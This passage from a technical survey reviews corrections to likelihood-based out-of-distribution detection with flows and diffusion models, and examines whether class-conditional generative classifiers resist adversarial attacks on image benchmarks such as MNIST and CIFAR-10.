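*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* turns the typical-set explanation into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs, which rejects the whole batch if

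$$\left|\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m)\;-\;\hat{H}\;\right| > \epsilon$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, an estimate of the model's entropy. To set $\epsilon$, Nalisnick and colleagues drew many random batches of the same size from held-out familiar images, computed the left-hand side for each, and took the value that 99% stayed below. The test assumes that unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in average likelihood.

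With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, while rejecting about 1% of batches of CIFAR-10 photographs. Larger batches help because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose the negative log-likelihood of photographs has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits per value, and that of house numbers is 1 bit per value lower on average. A typical house number is then only 1.25 standard deviations from the average photograph, but for averages of ten images the gap is about four standard deviations.

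A classifier that receives pictures one at a time, from mixed sources, cannot use this advantage. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, tried a similar two-sided score on single images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 84.5% for house numbers but 45.8% for the celebrity faces of CelebA, slightly worse than guessing. (Their comparison table also gives the original test an AUROC of 42.0% on house numbers. That figure is evidently the share of rejected pairs, which is a different measure.)

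Even large batches do not help when the two datasets' average likelihoods coincide. With the CIFAR-10 model, the test rejected only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. With Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood for CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average for new faces was, so no threshold could have worked. The outcome also depends on the type of model. When models trained on Fashion-MNIST were tested on NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, the test rejected 99% of batches of two images with a variational autoencoder but only 1% of batches of 25 with PixelCNN.

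### Dividing by a background model

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports the paradox in DNA sequences. The task was to detect sequences from bacteria that a classifier had not learned, but the likelihood from a generative model reached an AUROC of only 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C bases in a sequence, which can be similar in quite different bacteria.

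They therefore assumed that every input has a background part $x_B$, which follows such general statistics, and a semantic part $x_S$, which contains the patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. A second model $p_0$ that describes the background equally well but the semantic part less well would then cancel the first factor:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} \approx \log p(x_S) - \log p_0(x_S)$$

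A low ratio marks an input as unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues obtained $p_0$ by training the same kind of network on copies of the training data in which they had replaced randomly chosen values, usually 10% to 20%. The replacement should destroy the specific patterns and leave the general statistics intact. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a later method that applies the same kind of subtraction to a classifier's features.

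In the comparison by Serrà and colleagues, the likelihood ratio reached an AUROC of 91.2% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model. With flows, Kim and Yoon measured 85.1% on the same pair, and Kamkari and colleagues only 29.9%. The assumption that both models describe the background equally well may hold for only some architectures.

The ratio can also make detection worse where plain likelihood already works. When Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 98.7% and the ratio had 30.2%. The CIFAR-10 photographs are more complex than the house numbers, so presumably both models give them low likelihood, and dividing one likelihood by the other removes the difference that made the photographs easy to detect.

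### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues blamed the complexity of the image itself. They took pictures of random noise, averaged the pixels within ever larger blocks, and found that the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model rose steadily as the pictures became simpler. Across a dozen datasets, the likelihood under such a model had a correlation of −0.90 or stronger with the size of the compressed image file. Their score subtracts that size:

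$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the size of the input after lossless compression, both terms are in bits per pixel value, and a high $S$ marks an input as unfamiliar. The score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that needs $L$ bits for a picture implicitly assigns it a probability of $2^{-L}$. Using it therefore means assuming that a general-purpose compressor responds to simplicity in the same way as the trained model, and that the trained model does much better than the compressor only on familiar pictures.

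The table shows the calculation for three pictures. The negative log-likelihoods are averages that Serrà and colleagues measured with a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The first two compressed sizes are assumptions, and the third follows because uniform noise with 256 brightness levels takes 8 bits per value.

| Picture | Model cost $-\log_2 p$ | Compressed size $L$ | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
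| One plain colour | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 2.21 | 4.50 | −2.29 |
| Random noise | 8.22 | 8.00 | 0.22 |

Raw likelihood ranks the plain picture as far more normal than the photograph, with a gap of 1.96 bits per value, or about 6,000 bits over 3,072 values. The correction reverses the order because the trained model saves more than 2 bits per value over the compressor on the photograph and none on the plain picture. It also gives the plain picture and the noise nearly the same score, although their likelihoods are at opposite extremes.

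On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the correction raised Glow's AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0%. It did less well on CIFAR-100, with 73.6% for Glow and 53.5% for PixelCNN++. The 73.6% is partly an artefact, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the training images. Measured the same way, new CIFAR-10 photographs had an AUROC of 61.8%, although they are not out of distribution.

The choice of compressor matters too. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, however, JPEG2000 did best, at 97.4%. Serrà and colleagues suggest using whichever compressor gives the smallest file for each image, which requires no unfamiliar data. In their experiments this was nearly always FLIF.

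### A second threshold for local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues, who traced the paradox to regions of high density and tiny volume, built a detector that accepts an input only if it passes two thresholds:

$$\log p(x) \ge \psi_L \quad\text{and}\quad \text{LID}(x) \ge \psi_{\text{LID}}$$

The first threshold rejects inputs of low density, and the second rejects inputs whose density is high only because the distribution around them has low local intrinsic dimensionality. The nearest-neighbour estimate of this dimensionality does not work here because an unfamiliar input has no close neighbours in the training data, so Kamkari and colleagues computed it from the model itself.

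For a flow, they measured how strongly small steps in the latent space change the picture. The singular values of the Jacobian matrix give this sensitivity along perpendicular directions, and the dimension is the number of singular values above a cut-off $\tau$. For a diffusion model, they added slight noise to the picture many times and recorded the directions in which the model would move the noisy copies. These directions point back towards the surface on which the model's data lies, so the number of independent directions is the number of dimensions the surface lacks. Subtracting this number from 3,072 gives the dimension of the surface.

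The value of $\tau$ was chosen so that the average dimension of a few training images matched a separate estimate from the training data. For a flow tested on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, this calibration gave an AUROC of 93.6%, compared with about 73% for fixed values of $\tau$ and 6.3% for the likelihood alone. For a diffusion model, the AUROC rose from 6.4% to 94.4%.

Neither threshold is enough alone. For a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the dimension threshold had an AUROC of only 1.4%, because CIFAR-10 images have the higher dimension, while the likelihood threshold had 98.7%. Using both thresholds also gave 98.7%, so the correction did not worsen detection in this easy case. It helped little when the test inputs were similar to the training data, with 56.2% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and it reached only 65.5% on CelebA.

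These AUROCs are somewhat optimistic. Two thresholds do not give a single ROC curve, so Kamkari and colleagues tried many threshold pairs and kept the best detection rate at each false-alarm rate. Choosing those pairs requires labelled unfamiliar images. In the house-number tests, the result is the same as using only the threshold that suits the unfamiliar data. A real system would have to fix both thresholds in advance, for instance by letting each reject 2.5% of familiar images. That would lower the detection rate, but probably not by much on dataset pairs that one threshold separates almost perfectly.

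### Newer corrections for flows

Kim and Yoon act on the input instead of the score. To offset the low entropy of simple images, their method adds more noise to images that look less familiar. It compares an image's features with those of all training images, using a network pretrained on ImageNet. If $\lambda$ is the highest cosine similarity it finds, the score is the flow's log-likelihood of a noisy copy:

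$$\log p(x+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\ \left((1-\lambda)\,\alpha\right)^2 I\right)$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$ throughout. Kim and Yoon compared this with older corrections on one type of flow, ResFlow. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent, with the training data named first:

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
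| Likelihood | 2.6 | 63.5 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Typicality | 88.7 | 36.3 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1 | 70.2 | 96.4 | 8.7 |
| Complexity correction | 79.4 | 62.5 | 99.1 | 34.1 |
| Added noise | 99.2 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Similarity $\lambda$ alone | 99.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The last row weakens the case for the method as a correction to likelihood, because the similarity from the pretrained network detects unfamiliar images at least as well without the flow. Kim and Yoon also gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without an image, and got 99.4% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. In that version, the flow can only convert the similarity into a likelihood.

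One experiment tested whether the flow adds anything by replacing the similarities with random numbers that scored only about 76% at separating the two groups. The combined score was 81.6% for a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. But the same flow's likelihood alone had scored 99.7% on that pair, so adding the random numbers made detection much worse. The ten pairs of datasets in the main comparison do not include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

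Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look at the path an input takes through the model. A continuous flow turns noise into data gradually, by moving each point with a learned velocity, and one can run it backwards from data to noise. A common training method encourages straight paths for familiar data. Cao and colleagues therefore measured how well the path $x(t)$ from noise $x(0)$ to data $x(1)$ keeps to a straight line:

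$$\text{COS} = \int_0^1 \cos\left[\,x(t)-x(0),\ x(1)-x(0)\,\right]dt$$

They applied this to a speech generator to find mispronounced sounds in recordings of 78 children. They scored only the part of the recording that contains the sound in question and treated the rest as context, to reduce the effect of the speaker's voice and background noise.

Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 64.1%, and in one example a mispronounced vowel in "cat" got a higher likelihood than a correct one. The straightness score alone was near chance, at 51.6%. Cao and colleagues also measured straightness relative to its value under a second condition, much as a likelihood ratio does. This relative score reached 73.8%, compared with 66.8% for the relative likelihood and 91.5% for a method based on speech recognition. They did not test the score on images, so its performance on house numbers is unknown.

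### Scores from diffusion models

Because diffusion models remove noise, they also allow a score that avoids likelihood altogether. One adds noise to a picture, lets the model $D$ clean it, and measures the error:

$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(\alpha x + \beta\varepsilon) - x\rVert^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its strength. The score assumes that the model restores familiar pictures better than unfamiliar ones.

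*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that denoising error can fail to flag unfamiliar pictures for much the same reason that likelihood can. The average error on unfamiliar pictures minus that on familiar ones is the sum of two terms. The first is a mismatch penalty that is never negative. The second is how much harder the unfamiliar pictures are to denoise when each kind has a denoiser made for it, and it is negative when the unfamiliar pictures are simpler. If the second term outweighs the penalty, the unfamiliar pictures get the lower error, just as low entropy can outweigh the mismatch in the likelihood.

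In their one-dimensional example, familiar data lies at −1 and +1, and unfamiliar data lies at 0. Heavy noise makes it impossible to tell which familiar point an input came from, so the model's best estimate is close to 0. The squared error is about 1 for familiar inputs and about 0 for unfamiliar ones. The model's uncertainty is still informative, because an input at 0 is the most ambiguous between the two familiar points.

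*DUO* therefore measures sensitivity as well as reconstruction error. It changes the noisy picture slightly in 32 random directions, records how strongly the activations in a middle layer respond, and sums the three largest components of that response. The final score is a weighted average of the two measurements, after scaling both on familiar images.

Two earlier scores also use the geometry of the denoiser. *EigenScore* (2025) measures how much the possible clean versions of a noisy picture vary in their main directions. Barkley (2025), in *SCOPED*, combines the slope and the curvature of the log-density into one number, then fits a kernel density to the values for familiar images, so that unusually high and unusually low values both count as abnormal. Javid and colleagues compared these scores on 12 pairs of datasets. The AUROCs in percent, again with the training data first, include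 the following:

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CelebA | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 94.4 | 61.8 | 49.6 | 81.7 |
| *SCOPED* | 65.8 | 55.3 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| *EigenScore* | 81.0 | 88.0 | 42.7 | 83.8 |
| *DUO* | 98.6 | 87.6 | 54.4 | 89.7 |

*DUO* has the best average and takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for *EigenScore*. It is weakest when trained on CIFAR-100, where it barely beats guessing on celebrity faces and reaches only 65.7% on CIFAR-10, although it does well when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100.

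Published results for the same method can vary so much that a small lead over another method means little. For LMD, a score based on using a diffusion model to fill in hidden parts of an image, Barkley and colleagues list 99.2% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, while Javid and colleagues measured 82.1%. Results also vary for WAIC, which lowers the likelihood where several generative models disagree. Its developers reported 100% on the same pair, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its performance, and Javid and colleagues got 76.0%.

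A much simpler method does better than any of these scores. Barkley and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis distance, without class labels, to features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. Over nine of the same pairs, this method's average AUROC was 99.0%, against 96.9% for *DUO*, and it needs only one network pass per image. DINOv3 has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from far more data than a diffusion model trained on one small dataset. The diffusion scores are still useful for kinds of data that no pretrained network covers.

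### Choices that depend on unfamiliar data

Some corrections can be set up without unfamiliar examples. The typicality test uses held-out familiar images, the complexity correction needs only a compressor, and *DUO* chooses its layer with rotated and flipped familiar images. For the likelihood ratio, however, Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage with a second unfamiliar set, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 images when the test set was house numbers. They also found that simulated unfamiliar data could replace the second set.

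Even a correction that needs no tuning has a guess about the unfamiliar data built into its formula. Kamkari and colleagues showed this by writing the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction in one form, $\log p(x) + \lambda\,m(x)$, where $m$ is the correction and $\lambda$ here is its weight. Weights that helped when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and house numbers were the unfamiliar data hurt when the two were swapped. Even with the best weights they found, the complexity correction scored 77.1% on the swapped pair, while plain likelihood scored 98.7%. They concluded that both methods overfit to the well-known failures of likelihood, and that researchers had missed this because they often leave out the pairs on which likelihood already works.

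Of these corrections, the two-threshold test and *DUO* have the best evidence of working in both directions without such a guess. They score 98.7% and 99.5%, respectively, on house numbers against CIFAR-10. Both still perform poorly on some dataset pairs, and the evaluation of the two-threshold test used labelled unfamiliar images.

### Adversarial examples

The experiments behind these corrections use other datasets, random noise or mispronounced speech as abnormal inputs, but not adversarial examples. *PixelDefend* gives evidence that adversarially altered images have unusual likelihoods, but it uses the uncorrected score, and a correction could weaken that signal. For example, a perturbation that resembles faint noise makes an image both less likely under the model and harder to compress, and the complexity correction subtracts one effect from the other.

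Two-sided tests may also be easy to evade. In Kim and Yoon's noise experiment, adding noise to images of house numbers lowered their likelihood from above that of photographs to below it. At some noise strength in between, the two must have about the same likelihood, and a typicality test would then accept most of the noisy house numbers. An attacker could find that strength by querying the model's likelihood, without access to its gradients.

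## Classifying and rejecting with class-conditional generative models

A score based on $p(x)$ alone cannot choose a class, so it needs a separate classifier. A generative classifier can both classify and reject inputs with one set of models. It learns a density $p(x \mid y)$ of the raw input for each class and, by Bayes' rule, picks the class with the largest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. It can reject the input if this largest value is low. Lee and colleagues do the same with Gaussians fitted to a network's features.

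There is good reason to expect such a system to resist attack. Suppose pictures of trucks have a log-density between −120 and −100 under the truck model and about −160 under the ship model, and the system rejects any picture whose highest log-density is below −120. If an attacker only lowers a truck picture's log-density under the truck model to −170, the label changes to "ship", but the system rejects the picture because its highest log-density is now about −160. To get the picture accepted as a ship, the attacker must raise its log-density under the ship model to at least −120, which should require making it look like a ship.

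The argument holds only if the gap between the right class and the wrong one, at least 40 here, is large compared with the normal variation within a class, which is 20. A system can classify well and still reject badly, because only rejection depends on the absolute level of the densities.

### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, trained ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. The decoder $G_y$ for digit $y$ turns a latent vector $z$ into a picture. Apart from a constant, the score of an input under that digit is

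$$\ell_y(x) = -\min_z\left[\frac{\lVert x - G_y(z)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}\right]$$

The first term measures how closely the decoder can reproduce the input, and the second penalises unusual latent vectors. The method is called analysis by synthesis.

An attacker can fool the autoencoder's encoder like any other network, so Schott and colleagues used the encoder only in training. To classify an image, they tried 8,000 random latent vectors per digit and improved the best one for each digit with 50 steps of gradient descent. Classifying one small image therefore requires comparing it with 80,000 generated images and taking 500 gradient steps.

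They also changed the softmax:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)}$$

The constant $\eta$ restores some of the information about absolute density that an ordinary softmax cancels. For an image far from every digit, all the exponentials are small compared with $\eta$, so the ten probabilities approach 1/10. When Schott and colleagues altered random noise to raise the probability of one digit, ordinary networks gave high probabilities to unrecognisable images, but analysis by synthesis did not.

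Because the score depends on Euclidean distance, it comes with a guarantee. Ignore the penalty on $z$ for simplicity. Let $r$ be the distance from the input to the nearest picture that the true digit's decoder can produce, and $d$ the distance to the nearest picture from any other decoder. A change of length $\epsilon$ can increase $r$ by at most $\epsilon$ and reduce $d$ by at most $\epsilon$, so the answer cannot change as long as

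$$\epsilon < \frac{d - r}{2}$$

With $r = 3$ and $d = 6$, no change shorter than 1.5 can succeed. The full calculation gave an average guaranteed minimum length of 0.69 on the MNIST test images, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method of similar accuracy. The full calculation assumes that the search finds the best latent vector.

To measure robustness beyond the guarantee, Schott and colleagues ran many attacks under three measures of the size of a change: its Euclidean length ($L_2$), the largest change to any pixel ($L_\infty$) and the number of changed pixels ($L_0$). The table gives accuracy in percent and counts a picture as an error if any attack on it succeeded. "Adversarial training" means training a network on pictures that an attack has altered, here with $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. The "rounded" models first turn every pixel black or white.

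| Model | No attack | $L_2$ up to 1.5 | $L_\infty$ up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, rounded | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Nearest training image | 96.9 | 53 | 22 | 34 |
| Adversarial training | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

Adversarial training protected the network against the kind of change used in training but not against changes to a few pixels. Analysis by synthesis did much better on $L_2$ and $L_0$, and the altered digits that fooled it often looked to people like something between two digits. But neither version is robust under all three measures. Rounding alone takes an ordinary network from 0% to 64% on $L_\infty$, so the generative model accounts for only part of the 77%. The plain version's 8% is less surprising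 given that changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an $L_2$ length of 8.4, far beyond the 1.5 in the $L_2$ column.

Schott and colleagues warned that their search for $z$ blocks the gradients on which many attacks rely, which might make the model look more robust than it is. They partly compensated by including attacks that need no gradients and one designed for this model. The bigger limitation was the kind of data the method could handle, as it classified only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly in a preliminary test.

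### Which structures resist attack, and what likelihood detects

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, compared seven ways of connecting the picture $x$, the label $y$ and the latent vector $z$. Four of the models were fully generative. The most robust overall was

$$p(x, z, y) = p(z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid z)$$

Its decoder does not receive the label, so all the evidence about the class has to pass through $z$, which had 64 dimensions for digits and 128 for photographs. A smaller $z$ made the model even more robust to $L_\infty$ attacks.

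The photographs showed only airplanes and frogs. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, two of the generative models had classified fewer than half of the pictures correctly. Under projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, the bottleneck model still classified 65.6% of the airplanes and frogs correctly, compared with 22% to 26% for the other three. When the attack used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the bottleneck model's accuracy fell to 37.6%, still more than twice that of the others. On MNIST, however, the bottleneck model lost its advantage under the momentum attack, and its accuracy fell to 5.0%.

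Li and colleagues used three rules for rejecting inputs, each set to raise false alarms on 5% of the clean training images:

- The marginal rule rejects a picture if $\log p(x)$ is low.
- The joint rule rejects it if $\log p(x, y)$ is low for the predicted class $y$.
- The divergence rule rejects it if the class probabilities differ too much from those that pictures of the predicted class usually receive.

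When the attacker did not know about the detector, the two density rules caught one-step attacks on digits once the changes reached size 0.3 and were plainly visible. They missed attacks of size 0.1 on the airplane and frog images, though these were also visible and usually fooled the classifier. The divergence rule, which needs no density model, caught over 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on digits, because that attack stops where the two most probable classes are nearly tied. When the attacker also targeted the detector, detection fell but the classifier's accuracy rose, so the attacker could not fully defeat both the detector and the classifier.

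Li and colleagues suspected that squared error per pixel is a poor way to compare photographs, so they trained the same kinds of model on features from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network instead of on pixels. These models reached about 90% accuracy on all ten classes, and their robustness and detection were both better than the ordinary network's. Features from a middle layer worked better than features from later layers.

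### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can fool

Weak results on photographs might simply mean that the density models were not good enough. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that a better fit does not guarantee safety. Choose any tolerance for the model's error, any level of confidence and any maximum size $\Delta$ for the attacker's changes. In enough dimensions there is then a data distribution $p$ and a model $q$ such that:

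- the Kullback–Leibler divergences between $p$ and $q$ are below the tolerance in both directions;
- more than a third of inputs, all of them classified correctly and confidently, have an adversarial example within distance $\Delta$;
- the true class of the adversarial example is unchanged, the model is confident of the wrong class, and the density it assigns is at least the median, so a threshold on density will not catch it.

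The proof constructs such a case from two equally common classes, with points spread evenly within each region. A class 0 point lies in a ball of radius 1 with a small probability $\lambda_1$, and otherwise in a thin shell around it, between radius 1 and $1+\Delta$. A class 1 point lies in the same ball with an even smaller probability $\lambda_2$, and otherwise in a distant shell between radius 2 and 3. The model fits class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the thin shell together.

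In $d$ dimensions, the inner ball makes up only $(1+\Delta)^{-d}$ of that combined volume, so the model places almost no class 0 points there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class 0 inside the ball is

$$p(0 \mid x) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}, \qquad q(0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda_2 (1+\Delta)^d}$$

If $\lambda_1$ is much larger than $\lambda_2$, and $\lambda_2$ is much larger than $(1+\Delta)^{-d}$, the correct class in the ball is 0, but the model confidently predicts class 1. The attacker takes a class 0 point from the thin shell and moves it inward by at most $\Delta$. This raises the point's density under the model, because both classes have some density in the ball.

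The divergences stay small if $\lambda_1$ is below roughly the tolerance divided by $d\log(1+\Delta)$. The confidence requirement is met if $\lambda_1$ exceeds a multiple of $(1+\Delta)^{-d}$. This lower bound shrinks much faster than the upper bound as $d$ grows, so some $\lambda_1$ satisfies both conditions when $d$ is large enough.

With $d = 3{,}072$, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, $\Delta = 0.01$, $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_2 = 10^{-6}$, $(1+\Delta)^d$ is about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$. Inside the ball, class 0 has a true probability of 99%, but the model gives class 1 a probability above 99.99999%. The model misclassifies about one ordinary input in 20,000, and both divergences are about 0.001 nats or less. Yet an attacker can make it misclassify almost half of all inputs, and each successful move multiplies the density by about 19 million.

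The model's class 0 density in the ball is too low by a factor of nearly two billion, but so few points fall there that this barely changes the average error. Zhang and colleagues explain the likelihood paradox by the same weakness of averages. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on a good fit, but it does not show that photographs have this geometry. Fetaya and colleagues note that the construction depends on the shape of the data.

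### Why robustness collapses on CIFAR-10

Their experiments give a more practical reason for the failure on photographs. They trained versions of Glow with a separate latent Gaussian for each class. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average of

$$-\log p(x, y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

and the second term hardly matters. On CIFAR-10 the model needed 3.47 bits per pixel value, or about 10,700 bits per picture. A model that ignores the picture and guesses the class at random pays only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits for doing so, about 0.03% of the total. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to learn the classes, and its accuracy was just 56.8%. An explicit classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the fit to 3.54 bits per value. PixelCNN++ behaved similarly, going from 25.5% to 85.8% accuracy while its cost rose from 3.05 to 3.34 bits.

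Even the more accurate Glow model does not meet the condition that the argument for robustness depends on. To assign 99.999% probability to the right class among ten, the model needs a log-likelihood gap of only about 14 nats, or 20 bits, between that class and the others. The detector's threshold was 4.0 bits per value, so the negative log-likelihood of an average image could rise by about 1,400 bits before the detector rejected it. An unaltered image of a truck with the label "ship" is therefore not an outlier, and an attacker does not need to make it look like a ship. Fetaya and colleagues confirmed that the log-likelihood gap between the right class and the best wrong one is much smaller than the ordinary variation between images.

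They then attacked the system in two ways. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients. The boundary attack uses none: it starts from a different picture that already gets the wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping that label. In the version that also targets the detector, it starts from a real picture of the wrong class and must stay above the density threshold. The table gives the percentage of attacks on the model with the classification loss that fooled both classifier and detector, within an $L_2$ distance of 1.5 for MNIST and 0.13 for CIFAR-10:

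| Data | Attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 17 |
| MNIST | Boundary | 43 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67 | 100 |

The boundary attack succeeded every time against the CIFAR-10 detector, even though the detector's threshold was so strict that it also rejected 21% of ordinary test images. Someone who tried only the gradient attack would have concluded that the detector works.

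Blending pairs of pictures from different classes showed why the boundary attack fails on digits. The density drops between two digits, and only 0.5% of the blending paths stayed above the threshold throughout. With photographs, the density rose slightly on average between the two pictures, and the detector accepted every blend. An attacker can therefore change a ship into a truck without passing through a region of low density.

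Fetaya and colleagues pasted MNIST digits onto greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs to test whether the classes or the backgrounds cause this. The digits were as easy to classify as before, with 98% accuracy, but the model again assigned high density to blends. The problem therefore comes from the amount of image detail unrelated to the class. They concluded that density modelling by likelihood and robust classification may fundamentally conflict.

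Later work removed two of the suspected causes and still found no robustness. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) used a diffusion model to compute the likelihood of a picture under each label. The model reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly as good as a comparable ordinary network, and its 3.11 bits per value was a better fit than Glow's. It also gave blended pictures lower likelihood than real ones. Yet projected gradient descent made it misclassify all 216 pictures tested, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value or an $L_2$ length of 0.5. Each pass through the model and back took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor.

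Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that MNIST was a special case. Euclidean distance between digits roughly matches how different they look, so a model built on that distance is robust almost by design, but it is a poor guide to whether two photographs look alike.

### Training class densities against attacks

If likelihood is the wrong objective, one can train the class models for robustness directly. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) trained one network $d_k$ for each CIFAR-10 class. Each network learns to give high outputs for pictures of class $k$ and low outputs for pictures of the other nine classes, even after an attack has altered the latter to raise the output. Yin interprets $e^{d_k(x)}$ as a density without its normalising constant. The classifier picks the class with the largest $d_k(x) + c_k$, where the learned number $c_k$ makes up for the missing constant. These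 corrections only raised accuracy from 88.12% to 88.15%.

The ten networks together classified 72.3% of pictures correctly under adversarial $L_2$ changes of up to 0.5, compared with 70.2% for an adversarially trained softmax network of similar total size. They did worse on clean pictures, at 88.1% against 90.8%. Their advantage on attacked pictures grew with the size of the attack, even though Yin had trained with smaller changes than the softmax network's developers had. Yin used the test set to decide when to stop training, so a lead of two points is not decisive.

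The term "density" applies only loosely here. Without the attacks, a network trained to separate one class from the others estimates the ratio of their densities. This ratio can be high even for an image unlike any of the classes. The results are evidence of robust classification, but they do not establish that a low output is a sound reason to reject an input. The method is also impractical for large numbers of classes because it needs a separate network for each one.

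### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model can classify without any further training if it accepts a class label as an input. The classifier adds noise to the picture at many strengths and has the model predict that noise once for each label. It then picks the label with the smallest average error:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-E_y}}{\sum_c e^{-E_c}}, \qquad E_y = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w_t \lVert \hat\epsilon(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

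Here $x_t$ is the image with noise $\epsilon$ added at strength $t$, $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's prediction of that noise, and $w_t$ is a weight. Apart from a constant, $-E_y$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid y)$, so classifying with $E_y$ still applies Bayes' rule, but with an approximate density.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested the idea on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. They also added a cleaning step, which takes five small steps towards higher likelihood, ignoring the labels, before the classifier gets the picture. Accuracies are in percent:

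| Method | No attack | $L_\infty$ up to 8/255 | $L_2$ up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 |
| Cleaning, then an ordinary network | 87.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Cleaning, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Adversarial training on $L_\infty$ changes | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 |

These systems do not reject any inputs, so the figures measure only classification. The score-based classifier computes its likelihood along a single path from picture to noise, while the diffusion classifier averages errors over many noisy copies. Both use diffusion models, so the averaging may matter more for robustness than the density. For $L_\infty$ attacks, most of the improvement comes from cleaning the input, which also protects an ordinary network.

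Chen and colleagues also report that an "optimal" diffusion classifier, defined as the model with the smallest error on the training and test pictures together, reached 100% accuracy under attack. They take this as support for accurate density estimation. But such a model in effect compares each altered test picture with its own original, so the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new pictures.

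The 75.7% also depends on how strong the attack was. Computing exact gradients through five cleaning steps took too much memory, so the attack approximated them. With one step, using exact gradients lowered accuracy only from 69.9% to 69.5%, which suggests the approximation works well there but doesn't show that it does for five. A weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. In the same paper, better gradients cut the accuracy of DiffPure, an earlier defence that cleans pictures with a diffusion model, from 71.3% to 44.5%.

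*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that RobustBench, a standard public ranking, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation at test time because tailored attacks have often broken them. The leading entries all rely on adversarial training, and the best recipes use diffusion models only to generate extra training images.

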